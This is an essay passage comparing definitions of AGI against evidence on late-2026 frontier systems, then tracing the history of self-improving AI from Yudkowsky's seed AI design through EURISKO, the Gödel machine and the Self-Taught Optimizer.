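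Two of DeepMind's founders also use AGI in different senses. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915 (Free Press Journal, October 2026). Nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail that test, so Hassabis is in effect comparing the machine with the whole species, including its rarest members, rather than with a typical person, as Legg does.

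### A frontier system of late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the natural test case because most of the argument has been about it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Other AI systems have gone further in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with a machine checking the proof. They also helped to separate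 major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty in those ten days. A 16-year-old student produced solutions to some combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline run from her laptop.

Almost no one could have done this work unaided. VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. This human involvement matters under the Charter, which requires a high degree of autonomy, and under Hassabis's test, which requires the machine to come up with the new idea itself.

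The achievements also belong to several systems. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it, though outside experts had not yet examined it. AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. This is an objection to pooling the evidence under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which refers to "an AI", but it may not be one under the Charter's definition, which is worded in the plural.

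AI models still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) from 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

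These figures probably exaggerate how often models slip on easy tasks in general, because the questions come from known failures. Random slips would also produce a fall to about 86%, because a system with a 3% chance of error on each try gets five in a row right only 86% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, but a person who misread one picture would probably notice on a second look, and an employer usually cares whether a job is done correctly every time.

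Language models are weaker at physical control. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It is remarkable that a language model can do this at all, but an employer would not keep a warehouse worker who failed 39 of every 100 attempts.

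The evidence on office work is harder to interpret. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Wu describes as closer to real office procedures. Without human scores on the same tasks, we cannot conclude from the 41.4% score that Astra is worse than an office worker.

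Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scores only 12% on their benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. They chose the domains where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, leaving out government, real estate and insurance, and they reject weighting a benchmark by each sector's share of the economy. The score is therefore good evidence that there are still hard professional tasks AI can't do, but it is a poor measure of the proportion of all paid work AI can do.

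Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Short test questions would not reveal this kind of poor judgement over months, although this is only one shop and many human shopkeepers lose money too.

Huxiu also gives an example of the memory problem. Astra discards the shorthand it invents for each ARC-AGI-3 game, whereas a person who had played the games would probably be better at similar ones next week. A developer could have the system save its notes and reread them later. Whether this counts as memory depends on whether one is testing the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, and accept the awkward result that the same model then becomes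 more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

On this evidence, the definitions return quite different verdicts on a frontier system of late 2026:

| Definition | Compared with | To pass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five minutes, typed | An ordinary person | Judges cannot tell | Passed |
| Nilsson's employment test | People in important jobs | Could automate the jobs | Not met if the list includes much manual work |
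| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | A typical worker | Most professions | Probably not met |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every task, better and more cheaply | Not met |
| OpenAI's Charter | Human workers | Most economically valuable work, autonomously | Unmeasured, probably not met |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | The median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks | Arguably met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | 100% in ten domains | Very probably not met |
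| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | No pass mark | Unmeasured |
| Legg's minimal AGI | A typical person | What people can typically do | Close |
| Hassabis's AGI | The full human range | All of it, including great discoveries | Not met |

AGI Society's verdict on the Turing test relies on evidence from earlier versions of GPT rather than a new test of Astra. A 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures would be a more serious challenge.

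The verdict on Competent AGI is the most debatable, because nobody has agreed on the list of tasks. Astra writes, programs, calculates and explains better than most people who do those things, and it learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median player. That looks like the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks, but a list with a lot of visual work or months-long projects might lower Astra's rating to Emerging.

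A newer score on the Hendrycks scale would be useful. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of March that GPT-5 was still the most capable system tested. Astra would very likely score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, and somewhat higher on vision. A score of 100% would require full marks for long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, and for vision, where the best models still make mistakes that people do not.

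The mathematical achievements make little difference to whether AI meets these definitions. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics on the Hendrycks scale, which stops at the level of an educated adult, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis could not raise its score. Such proofs do not help meet Legg's definition either, because people do not typically prove famous conjectures. The achievements count most under Hassabis's definition, but human strategists helped, which is a serious qualification. Small weaknesses matter much more, because machines that cannot do one kind of task fail any definition that requires every kind.

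Legg does not seem to think that minimal AGI has arrived. Digg reported that in November 2026 he provisionally estimated a 65% chance that it would exist before 2028.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at a press briefing for the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. In an interview, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

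The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, quickly objected. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model was a genuine advance, but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where nobody can check the answers automatically. He later accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied the most striking of Astra's scores, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that this benchmark measures only one part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

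*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, disagrees with the critics and makes a fair point about them. Marcus co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but he replied to Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. Completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. If so, a system could fail them and still be as capable as a well-educated adult. However, Astra very probably fails the Hendrycks standard too, so Marcus's change of standard does not make Huang's claim correct.

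Some researchers think AGI already exists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He and Peter Norvig had made the same claim in a 2023 essay. Predicting the next word in any text requires much knowledge about the world, and the resulting models could do many things that nobody had trained them to do. On this view, even an early chatbot that wasn't very good was general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

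Goertzel and Joscha Bach both disagree. They belonged to the small community that took up the term AGI. Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people from much less. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how efficiently a system learns, so no performance score would answer it. Goertzel's is an odd argument against human-level AI, because a machine that could do everything he can, only faster, would meet most of the definitions in this field.

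Aguilera Briones set out to test this type of claim systematically. The version he chose is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He constructed it himself from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, so it is not a quotation from Huang or anyone else. He then judged it by five families of definition:

- **Performance on tasks.** The claim can succeed, provided that everyone accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough.
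- **Economic substitution.** The result is indeterminate without evidence that AI can replace workers on a large scale.
- **Levels of capability.** The claim fails, because *Levels of AGI* had placed the systems at Emerging.
- **Psychological testing.** The claim fails, because GPT-5's abilities were too uneven.
- **Efficiency in learning new skills.** The claim fails, on the ARC-AGI evidence of 2025.

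He also considers a sceptical position that rejects any single threshold, and which therefore gives no verdict.

He criticized the claim for a sort of bait and switch. The psychological definition requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the board, but the claim uses the same adult as its standard and requires only better performance on "many" tasks. This criticism still holds in late 2026, though the individual verdicts have aged less well. The placement at Emerging and the ARC-AGI scores look equally dated, which leaves psychological testing as the clearest failure. He also faulted OpenAI's Charter for not stating its position on autonomy, although its definition begins with the words "highly autonomous".

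### Facts or thresholds

Much of the dispute is about thresholds. Brockman and Marcus could probably agree on nearly all of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy, which are terms of approval that competent people keep disagreeing about whatever the evidence. He predicts that further progress in AI will not by itself settle the argument.

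That seems too pessimistic. The choice of threshold matters when a system is above some and below others, as Astra is. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, including seeing, remembering and plumbing, nearly all of the human-comparison definitions would give the same answer, and the remaining disagreement would be about consciousness or creativity. Huxiu argues instead that AI can't have crossed the line, because if it had, there would be no controversy. But people with different lines in mind can disagree even when AI has crossed one of them. The controversy is evidence that AI hasn't met the strictest definitions, but it isn't much evidence about the others.

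Some of the missing information is factual, so arguing about the meaning of "AGI" will not supply it. Nobody has measured what share of paid work Astra could do without supervision, or how it compares with a representative sample of adults in attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests for several of these faculties do not yet exist. There is therefore not yet enough evidence to tell whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition.

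People can also seem to disagree when they are talking about different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Who benefits from the wording

The companies that build AI also write many of the definitions, and they have a financial stake in them. The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang's post also said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming online. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had just called the town the birthplace of AGI. Huang's declaration is weak evidence because he gave no definition and his company sold the chips, though he could still be right. Investors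 seem to have found it weak too, since Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, wrote about why the market did not care. Critics also have interests, such as a public bet or a reputation for scepticism.

The term "AGI" once had contractual force for OpenAI. Under its partnership with Microsoft from 2019, OpenAI initially had the right to decide whether AGI had arrived, according to public reports that Aguilera Briones cites. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. A later declaration would therefore have benefited Microsoft at OpenAI's expense. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and the remaining payments independent of any technological milestone.

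After that, announcing AGI no longer had consequences for either company under the contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI a very poorly defined term shortly before the launch of Astra, according to Wu. At the launch, reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

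## The original design for a self-improving AI

Seed AI began as a plan for building an AGI, whereas definitions of AGI leave open how to build one. Yudkowsky developed the plan from *Coding a Transhuman AI* into *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and then *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which gives the fullest account. All three describe a system that nobody had built. Yudkowsky grants that the 2002 account is descriptive rather than constructive. It describes the parts a mind needs and what each must do, but mostly not how to program them.

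In 1999 Matt Gingell, who had skimmed an early version, objected that anyone who had written a program that could understand and improve itself in an open-ended way would already have solved the interesting part. Yudkowsky replied "Precisely", and said that this was the entire problem of seed AI. In 2002 he guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it friendly.

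### Against a single principle

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years looking for a simple principle behind intelligence, much as physicists had found simple laws behind many different phenomena. He called this "physics envy". Researchers on one project would decide that the secret was logic, those on another that it was parallel processing, and the field would drop each idea when intelligence failed to appear. He compared intelligence to the body, where the heart has a particular job and the person dies without it. He thought general intelligence likewise needs many specialised parts that depend on one another, and that no single part is its essence.

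He thought the most damaging mistake was to program high-level thinking directly, without the machinery underneath. Researchers who wanted a computer to add, but had no idea how a processor does it, would type in facts, such as that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. For 32-bit numbers the full list would have about 18 billion billion entries, one for each pair, and the researchers would soon be debating the "common-sense problem" for addition. A processor avoids this by applying a few rules one level down, to the binary digits.

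Many AI programs of the time stored knowledge as a network of linked labels, such as "hamburger". If someone renamed every label at random, no one could tell from the program which label had meant hamburger and which had meant chair. Yudkowsky conceded that the analogy with addition was partly unfair, since it doesn't prove that AI's real problems had the same cause.

### The five levels

His alternative has five levels, each of which depends on the one below:

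| Level | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data, the counterpart of neurons | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Systems like vision, which detect simple features and then more elaborate ones | Programmers design them |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns such as "red" or "light bulb" | The AI learns them from experience |
| Thoughts | Structures of concepts, roughly like sentences | The AI assembles them for the moment |
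| Deliberation | Explaining, predicting, planning and designing | Sequences of thoughts carry it out |

In one exercise, Yudkowsky tried to picture a triangular light bulb and saw a pyramid with smoothed edges. On his account, the concept "triangular" acted on a mental image of a light bulb. The triangle became a pyramid because a bulb is solid, and the edges became round because sharp glass edges could cut someone. He reported that all this took less than a second and that he noticed only glimpses of it. He offered the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence.

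In this design, the AI must therefore be able to use a concept to recognise its instances and to alter a mental image, combine it with other concepts, and learn it from experience with a feasible amount of computing. Yudkowsky thought that each of these was hard and that doing them all together was the fundamental challenge. He proposed that the feature detectors in a modality should also run in reverse, so that the AI could use the same machinery to recognise a triangle and to imagine one. This is a requirement for the design and doesn't explain how the AI would learn the concepts.

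Yudkowsky wanted the AI to form its own concepts rather than have programmers write them. Evolution gave people the visual circuits they use to see a butterfly, but everyone has to learn what a butterfly is. He expected hand-written concepts to be less rich than learned ones. The AI's other parts might also be unable to modify them, and the AI would miss whatever it would have learned by forming them itself.

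In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how the work would proceed. The parts would first have to work separately, then together to produce one thought the programmers had planned. Programmers would write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and see whether the AI could form it again, eventually in a simulated world where the concept was obviously useful. "Three" would come next, and then "number", which he expected to be extremely difficult. A system partway along might learn noughts and crosses. In the background, rules of thumb would improve other rules of thumb, as in Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO. Later the AI would move from Flare, a programming language planned for the project, to machine code it had written itself. After that, the work would look more like teaching than programming.

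### A sense for code

For the early stages, Yudkowsky suggested three artificial senses and advised against copying human ones. In order of difficulty, the three were for colliding billiard balls, a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and computer code. The sense for code, which he also called a "codic cortex" by analogy with the visual cortex, matters most for self-improvement. He compared a human programmer, who lacks this sense, to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time.

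In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) uses the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses. A person reads it line by line and works out what the lines do together. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track and starts to reason about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. An AI with a codic cortex would see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. If a line followed a reference without first checking that it pointed to anything, which can crash a program, the AI would notice the omission as directly as a person sees an edge. One way to do this would be to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to learn how it behaves.

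The codic cortex would be a sense for perceiving code and would not write it. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, detect some of the same features, but Yudkowsky didn't count them as a codic cortex. He held that a sense has to belong to a larger system that forms concepts from what it perceives.

To work out what this sense should detect, Yudkowsky's 2002 paper uses a result about colour vision from Roger Shepard. The eye's three types of colour receptor are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because the way those surfaces reflect light varies along five to seven dimensions. Natural lighting varies along only three, so three types are just enough to see an object as the same colour at midday, in shade and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense is mainly for recognising the same thing under different conditions. His test for code uses two programs that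 compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program calls itself, and the other uses a simple loop. The codic cortex should perceive them as one algorithm in two orientations, much as people recognise a chess pawn when it is tilted.

Yudkowsky thought an AI with such a sense might beat people at programming before it matched them overall. In a 1999 message, he expected skill at improving code to come from several modules working together, including one for analysing causes and one for combining elements of a design. These modules would also contribute to other abilities, so improving them would help the AI with more than programming.

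### Weak and strong self-improvement

The 2002 paper makes the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement more precise by separating the improver from the content it works on. In human culture, the standard example of weak self-improvement, the content is knowledge and the improver is the brain, which stays roughly constant. Human evolution is also a weak case, because each useful gene opened up possibilities for others but natural selection itself did not improve.

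In strong self-improvement, better content makes the improver more intelligent. Suppose an AI rewrites the routine that searches its memory. When it next examines its planning routine, it recalls more of what is relevant, finds a flaw and fixes it. With better planning, it goes back to the memory routine and sees an improvement it missed the first time.

Goertzel had described three ways a brain could modify itself: learning new ways of learning without changing its circuits, altering the properties of its neurons, and replacing its neurons with something else. Yudkowsky classed the first as weak self-improvement and the other two as strong.

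He used the distinction to warn against drawing conclusions from history. Cultural knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, but an already powerful brain drove that growth from the start. A seed AI would begin with a very weak improver, so its early progress might be much slower than exponential and its later progress much faster.

Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he could see no real distinction. Baum argued that culture passes on ways of thinking, such as recursion and the axiomatic method, that improve intelligence "in a core way". He added that an intelligent system might have a fixed and very simple top level, like an auctioneer who only picks the highest bid, and improve only at the levels below. Yudkowsky answered that it hardly matters which level improves, since the AI can apply its whole intelligence to any of them. On culture, he challenged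 Baum to make his own neurons run a million times faster by thinking.

Baum seems right that culture changes the thinker as well as the thoughts, so weak and strong self-improvement differ in how deep the changes go. Yudkowsky's reply shows that culture can't make some improvements, but it doesn't show that an AI could make them easily. By then he had also slightly weakened his claim that a seed AI is strongly self-improving, saying he would now write that it should be possible to construct some minds that are.

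### From the programmers to the AI

At first, programmers design every component of a seed AI. Once the AI improves a component, it is partly responsible for that component's design, and any later increase in its intelligence may lead it to improve the component again. Yudkowsky called this "self-encapsulation". It happens one component at a time, so an AI that has done this with only a few small components benefits little. If the programmers then improve the AI, it may improve those components a second time, but this need not lead to a third round of improvements.

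The paper has four scales for tracking the process. The one for human-driven and AI-driven improvement is the easiest to compare with what has happened since:

| Stage | The AI's contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | No more than an optimising compiler, which makes code run faster but leaves its design alone |
| 2 | Improvements to a handful of components, useful mainly as a measure of progress |
| 3 | Possibly a significant share of the work, though progress depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity |
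| 4 | The same kind of improvements as the programmers make, but the programmers are better at it or have more working time |
| Next | About as much as the programmers |
| After that | More than the programmers |

The formal list stops at stage 4. Yudkowsky added the last two in the text, remarking that AI researchers generally considered such territory taboo.

Another scale describes how well the AI understands code. At the first stage, the AI can rearrange code without changing the algorithm. At the second, it can see what two implementations of the same data structure have in common. At the third, it can invent and test algorithms. At the fourth, it can connect the idea of intelligence, step by step, to its own source code and stored data.

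A separate scale measures whether improvements lead to further improvements. At the lowest level, the AI has a fixed set of tricks and stops improving when they run out. At the second, it can find more by searching, but each further gain requires exponentially more computing. At the third, it always has minor improvements available, but only the programmers can open up new kinds. At the highest level, the AI's own changes sometimes open up new kinds too. The scale for overall intelligence runs from tools through "prehuman" minds to "infrahuman" ones, which resemble human minds but are substantially weaker.

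The programmers dominate development at all four numbered stages. The LessWrong wiki's definition includes the words "without human intervention", which excludes this whole period. Yudkowsky called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He argued that an AI too weak to understand complicated systems would also be too weak to understand itself. It would have to start on small parts, with clear measures of success supplied by the programmers, and without significant intelligence it would never get past the level of a compiler. Four years earlier, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had expected the main obstacle to be architecture. An AI could speed up its existing abilities without understanding its own overall design, but it would need that understanding to write itself new ones. He guessed that this would be the last such obstacle, but attached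 "no great force" to the guess.

### Trained networks in place of designed parts

General ability eventually came from large language models, which are built differently. A model starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. Its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training rewards useful answers and correct solutions. The developers don't write a module for causality or a concept of three billiard balls. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) attribute the surge in general capabilities mainly to training on internet-scale data.

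This counts heavily against the 2002 paper's opening argument. A simple training rule, applied to a fairly uniform network, has gone much further than any collection of hand-designed parts, and it looks a lot like the single principle that Yudkowsky told researchers to stop looking for. His view may still be right about the trained network itself, which may well contain many specialised parts, since a short recipe can produce something very complicated, as 750 megabytes of DNA do for a human. But programmers can then get those parts without understanding them, which was the main task Yudkowsky set them in the paper. By 2006 he had stopped calling intelligence complex unless he had a specific complex process in mind, because the word explained nothing by itself.

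The paper contained much of the reasoning needed for a different conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks could learn any problem whose solutions improve gradually enough for the available computing power. He also saw that they are easier to train than ordinary code, because a small change to a network usually makes it at most slightly worse, while a small change to a program usually crashes it. Even so, he regarded networks as tools that might help in the early stages.

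Computing power turned out to matter far more than it did in the design. The paper suggests that a project with an impressive result might attract funding for hundreds of times as much hardware, which would then enlarge a mind that already worked. In practice, developers used hardware on that scale to get a working system in the first place.

The leading systems do not use hand-designed senses like those Yudkowsky proposed. Image networks learn their own edge detectors from photographs. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* suggests that networks seem to arrive at the same universal representation whether developers train them for one task or for general prediction. If that is right, Yudkowsky was correct that an AI must learn its concepts, but he left too much of the level below concepts to the programmers. The billiard-ball curriculum has no real successor either. Developers do train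 models in simulated environments, but usually after the models have learned from much of the internet.

Language models have nothing like the codic cortex, the separate sense for code that Yudkowsky described. They read code as text, with the same network they use for all other text. Yet they easily recognise the two Fibonacci programs as the same calculation. They can also explain what two implementations of a data structure have in common, which the 2002 paper described as beyond the AI of its day. They became very good at programming while still failing at some things that any adult can do, which is roughly the order Yudkowsky expected. But he expected the programming skill to depend on a special sense, and a huge supply of existing code and tests that show automatically whether new code works seem to have served that purpose instead.

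Yudkowsky's scale for overall intelligence fits GPT-5 less well. Its results on the Hendrycks scale show that it is substantially weaker than a human in some abilities but plainly not in others. Yudkowsky himself saw no reason to expect an AI to have a humanlike balance of strengths, so it is odd that he ranked minds on a single scale.

Language models differ from the design mainly in where their abilities lie. A seed AI's abilities were supposed to depend on code that it could read and change. The code that defines a language model is fairly short, and most of the model's ability is in its weights, which neither people nor models can read as a programmer reads a program. So no system has reached the last stage on the scale for understanding code. A model can improve the software that trains networks, but its developers usually have to train another network to benefit fully, which takes a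 lot of time and hardware. The nearest thing to a seed AI today is a series of models, each of which helps people build the next.

Such a series can still be strongly self-improving by the 2002 definition, because a better model is better at improving its successor. It does not need the self-understanding that was central to the design. Open-ended self-improvement is a further step. In June 2024, Hughes and colleagues still called it elusive, though they argued that the ingredients for open-ended AI were in place.

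In late 2026, the leading companies seem to be between stages 3 and 4 on the scale for human-driven and AI-driven improvement. Their models write much of the code, but people still choose most of the research directions, which matches stage 3. On well-specified problems, the models make the same kinds of improvements as the staff, which matches stage 4. The scale has no dates, but its order has held up so far. Yudkowsky also expected an immature AI to begin with small parts and clear measures of success, and these are still the kinds of tasks that people can most safely leave to a model.

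## Programs that have rewritten themselves

Nobody built the seed AI that Yudkowsky designed, but researchers have built several programs that rewrite parts of themselves and have specified another in full mathematical detail. All of them use a loop that proposes a change to the program, tests whether the change helps, and continues from whatever passes.

Running such a loop doesn't guarantee recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that optimises its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%. After a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, because the compiler runs faster but is no better at optimising.

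A program that rewrites itself may get better at tasks or better at improving programs, which is roughly the difference between weak and strong self-improvement. Researchers can test directly for strong self-improvement by giving the old and new versions the same program to improve, on the same budget, and comparing the results, but they have rarely done so.

| Program | What changes | What proposes the change | Test | What the loop keeps |
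|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO (1981) | Rules of thumb and concepts | Other rules of thumb | Internal ratings, simulated battles | Highly rated rules |
| Gödel machine (2003, a design) | Any of its software | A search through proofs | Proof that the change raises expected utility | The first change with a proof |
| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | A program that calls a language model | The current version of that program | Average score on sample tasks | The best candidate |
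| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A coding agent's tools and working methods | The agent | Coding benchmarks | Every version that can still edit code |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Algorithms, including some used in AI training | Language models | Automatic scoring | Strong and varied programs |
| AIDE² (2026) | A research agent's code | A separate agent that people built | Hidden scores on research tasks | A version that beats the best so far |

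### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived EURISKO in 1976 after an earlier program, AM, had stalled. AM discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that this worked because LISP happens to suit mathematics, so a small change to the code for one concept often produced another sensible concept. But AM could not find new heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, for the new fields it discovered. When Lenat applied similar changes to the heuristics, the results were almost always useless.

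His solution in EURISKO was to split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions, estimated worth and so on. Changing one slot then usually produced a different but meaningful rule. EURISKO stored heuristics as data like everything else, so one heuristic could create or edit another.

The program chose a topic, such as number theory or games, then a task within it, then a heuristic to apply, and afterwards reviewed what had happened. One heuristic was to split a topic into about three when its task list grew to more than four times the average length.

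Lenat also stored this control loop in a form the program could edit, hoping the program would improve it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", partly because the program was not good enough at programming. EURISKO could therefore revise its rules for making rules, but could not successfully revise the procedure that used them.

EURISKO became famous through a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players designed fleets of spaceships under a complicated rulebook and then fought with them. In 1981, most of the finalists entered fleets of about 20 agile, thinly armoured ships, each with one enormous weapon. EURISKO's very different fleet won easily. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), it won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

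It is unclear how much of this was the program's doing. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* credits EURISKO with discovering its own design principles, "with some help from its inventor". By some accounts, Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit. The forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* complains that he had never released the source code, and that his later work based on EURISKO seemed to have produced no other practical benefits. Other sceptics suspect that following the rule "try extreme designs" would have been enough to win.

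EURISKO's second victory is some evidence that the program had learned something general about fleet design, since Lenat was new to the game and the rules had changed. It is much weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement. Designing good fleets is a different skill from producing better heuristics, and Lenat did not publish a comparison of how well EURISKO's late heuristics and its original ones produced new heuristics.

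### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. It takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's essay *2006* (2007) describes its starting software, which has three parts:

- **Axioms.** These describe the machine's hardware, its own software, and whatever its designers know about the environment.
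- **A utility function.** This puts a number on how well things go, such as the total reward the machine can expect in future.
- **A proof searcher.** This works systematically through pairs consisting of a possible proof and a possible rewriting program. It stops when it finds a valid proof that running the program will increase utility.

Before a Gödel machine rewrites itself, it must prove that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, which might find a better one. This is why Schmidhuber could describe each rewrite as globally optimal.

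Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, including its axioms, and can delete its proof searcher. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one. The design also covers improvements to the machine's ability to improve itself. A faster proof searcher is valuable because of the later rewrites it makes possible, and the proof that justifies adopting it has to take those rewrites into account.

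Finding any proof is hard. A 300-bit proof, about 40 characters long, is one of roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of that length, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A clever search can skip most of these strings, but a proof about a real program would be far longer. Yampolskiy judges this brute-force approach theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible.

A second difficulty is that most useful changes have no provable benefit, and faster computers would not change that. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code. The tool might help the model or confuse it, depending on the model's training and the task. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that describe the model's behaviour precisely, and nobody has such axioms.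 The machine would also have to reject a beneficial change if the benefit did not follow from its axioms.

The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, or the utility function rewards the wrong thing, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes proving a gain in utility from proving that the machine can solve problems previously beyond its resources.

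### Replacing proof with testing

Later researchers settled for making a change and checking whether scores went up. Language models made this practical because they could propose plausible edits to code, whereas earlier programs had relied on blind search or hand-written rules.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program, the "improver". It gave GPT-4 a piece of code, asked for better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. To score a candidate improver *I*, they ran it on a set of tasks and averaged the results:

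score(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*s*)) over the tasks

Here *s* is the starting solution to a task, *I*(*s*) is the version the improver produces from it, and *u* is the task's scoring rule. The score therefore measures how well the improver improves other programs, which is unusually close to what matters.

The sample task was to recover a hidden pattern from noisy strings of ten bits. With GPT-4, one to three rounds of self-improvement raised the average score on new instances. The model produced standard search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One improved version of the improver also beat the original on five tasks not used in its development. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, its solutions scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original's. On a scheduling-like assignment problem, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

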